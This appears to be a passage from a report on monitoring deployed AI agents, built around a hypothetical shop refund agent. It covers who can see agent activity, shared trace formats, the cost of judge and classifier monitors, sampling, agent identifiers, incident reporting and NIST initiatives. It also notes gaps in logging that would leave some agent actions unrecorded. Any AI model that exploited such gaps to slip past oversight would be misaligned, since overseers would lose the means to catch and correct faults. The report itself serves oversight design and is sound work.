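Stein attributes the rise to general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. These tools can leave less informative logs. When the refund agent calls a refund tool, the log contains the order number and the amount. If it used a browser instead, the log might contain only the position of a click on the screen. A rule that holds refunds above $100 couldn't work from that record, so the shop would have to set the limit in the payment system.

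### Who can see what

Even a complete log covers only part of what an agent does, because different companies run the model, the business and the payment service. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, use "visibility" to mean information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. For the refund agent, it is divided roughly like this:

| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
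|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text going into and out of its model, for many customers | Whether a refund was right, or what happened to the customer afterwards |
| Shop | Its own log, orders, refunds and complaints | Changes inside the model, and whether other shops have the same fault |
| Payment company | Each refund and the account that requested it | The conversation that led to it |
| Researchers and the public | What companies choose to publish | Ordinary runs, and most faults |

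Suppose an updated model makes a serious error in one run out of 100,000. The shop would see one case every ten days and might treat each as a one-off. Fifty shops of the same size would see five cases a day in total, and if they compared cases, they could see a pattern within a week. The provider handles traffic for all 50, but it may not recognise the error, because it doesn't know which customer owns which account. A short report from each shop would let the provider search for similar runs.

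The provider may also be unable to read or share business customers' traffic because it has promised them privacy. If the shop runs an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on its own machines, the developer receives no traffic and can't withdraw a faulty version. The shop's own records can be incomplete too. Participants in NIST's workshops mentioned employees who use AI services through personal accounts, which leaves the employer with no record.

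People outside these companies know the least. Partnership on AI notes that policymakers, civil society groups and academics have limited information about how people use models, the effects of that use and which serious incidents occur. Rao and colleagues add that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. News outlets are far more likely to report a deleted database than 100 small mistaken refunds a day, so public lists of incidents probably include too few small, repeated faults.

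### Proposals, and the objections to them

Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format for agent traces that would cover the model, the tools and the data an agent used. One monitor could then work across many agents, and companies could more easily compare records after an incident. The main technical objection is the pace of change. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that a standard written today may be inadequate within a year. This is a good reason to keep the format small and have it record facts that will still be needed when models change, such as who approved a payment and how much it was.

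Cost is a stronger objection. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that it would be impractical for a bank to keep and process logs of every model call, reasoning step and tool call. The refund agent's logs are cheap to store, at about 400 megabytes a day. The larger expense is reading logs. At $2 per million tokens, it would cost about $12,000 a day for a judge to read 10,000 coding traces as long as those in TRAIL.

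They propose matching monitoring to risk, with less for an agent that summarises meetings than for one that checks loan applications. They also cite a saving at Anthropic, where classifiers that check a model's outputs had added 23% to computing costs. Running a light check on all traffic, and the expensive one only on suspicious cases, cut the added cost to about 1%. As with the shop's two judges, the expensive check can't catch anything that the light one misses.

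Sampling, another of their examples, needs more caution. Network engineers save money by logging as few as one packet (a small unit of network traffic) in 1,000. If the shop logged one run in 1,000, it would have ten records a day and only a 1% chance that any of them contained Fault B. Worse, when someone noticed a wrong address, the log would usually lack the old one. The shop should record every side effect and use sampling only to choose which runs someone reads.

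Agent identifiers would show outside services which agent made a request and on whose behalf. The payment company could then block the refund agent without blocking the shop's staff. Rao and colleagues describe one proposal for such identifiers that extends OAuth 2.0, a common standard for giving a program limited access to another service. But agent identifiers are not yet standard, and they can compromise people's privacy. Even if an identifier doesn't name anyone, the times and details of the agent's actions may reveal whose agent it is.

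A company that reports an incident may invite lawsuits, reveal how its product works or lose customers to a competitor that stays silent. Its logs may also contain personal data that it can't legally share without consent. Even a willing company may not know where to send its report. NIST's participants were unsure where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to security flaws, and existing incident databases use different criteria.

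However, a useful report doesn't need the whole log. For Fault A, the shop could state the model version, the kind of instruction that caused the fault, the rise in refunds, how long the fault went unnoticed and what revealed it. None of that would identify a customer, but outsiders couldn't verify the account from these details alone, so serious cases would still require an investigator with access to the records, as METR had at OpenAI.

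In January 2026, NIST published a request for information on the security of AI agents. It asked how deployers could monitor the environments where agents act, how mature the methods were, and what legal and privacy obstacles stood in the way. It also asked how far anyone had implemented ways to undo or roll back an agent's unwanted actions, which Ding and colleagues found to be rare in research. The answers would also help with ordinary faults, because a wrong address needs the same repair whether an attacker or a bad instruction caused it.

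In February, NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, and its cybersecurity centre proposed a project on how agents identify themselves and receive permissions. Rao and colleagues' report, which followed in March, documents the problems and leaves solutions to later work.

A deployer can settle some of these matters in its contract with the provider. The shop could ask for notice before the model changes, a minimum time for keeping logs, and a named contact who will search the provider's records when the shop reports a fault. A small shop may have too little bargaining power to get all three. In that case, it should at least find out how long the provider keeps its logs, so it knows how soon to ask for them.
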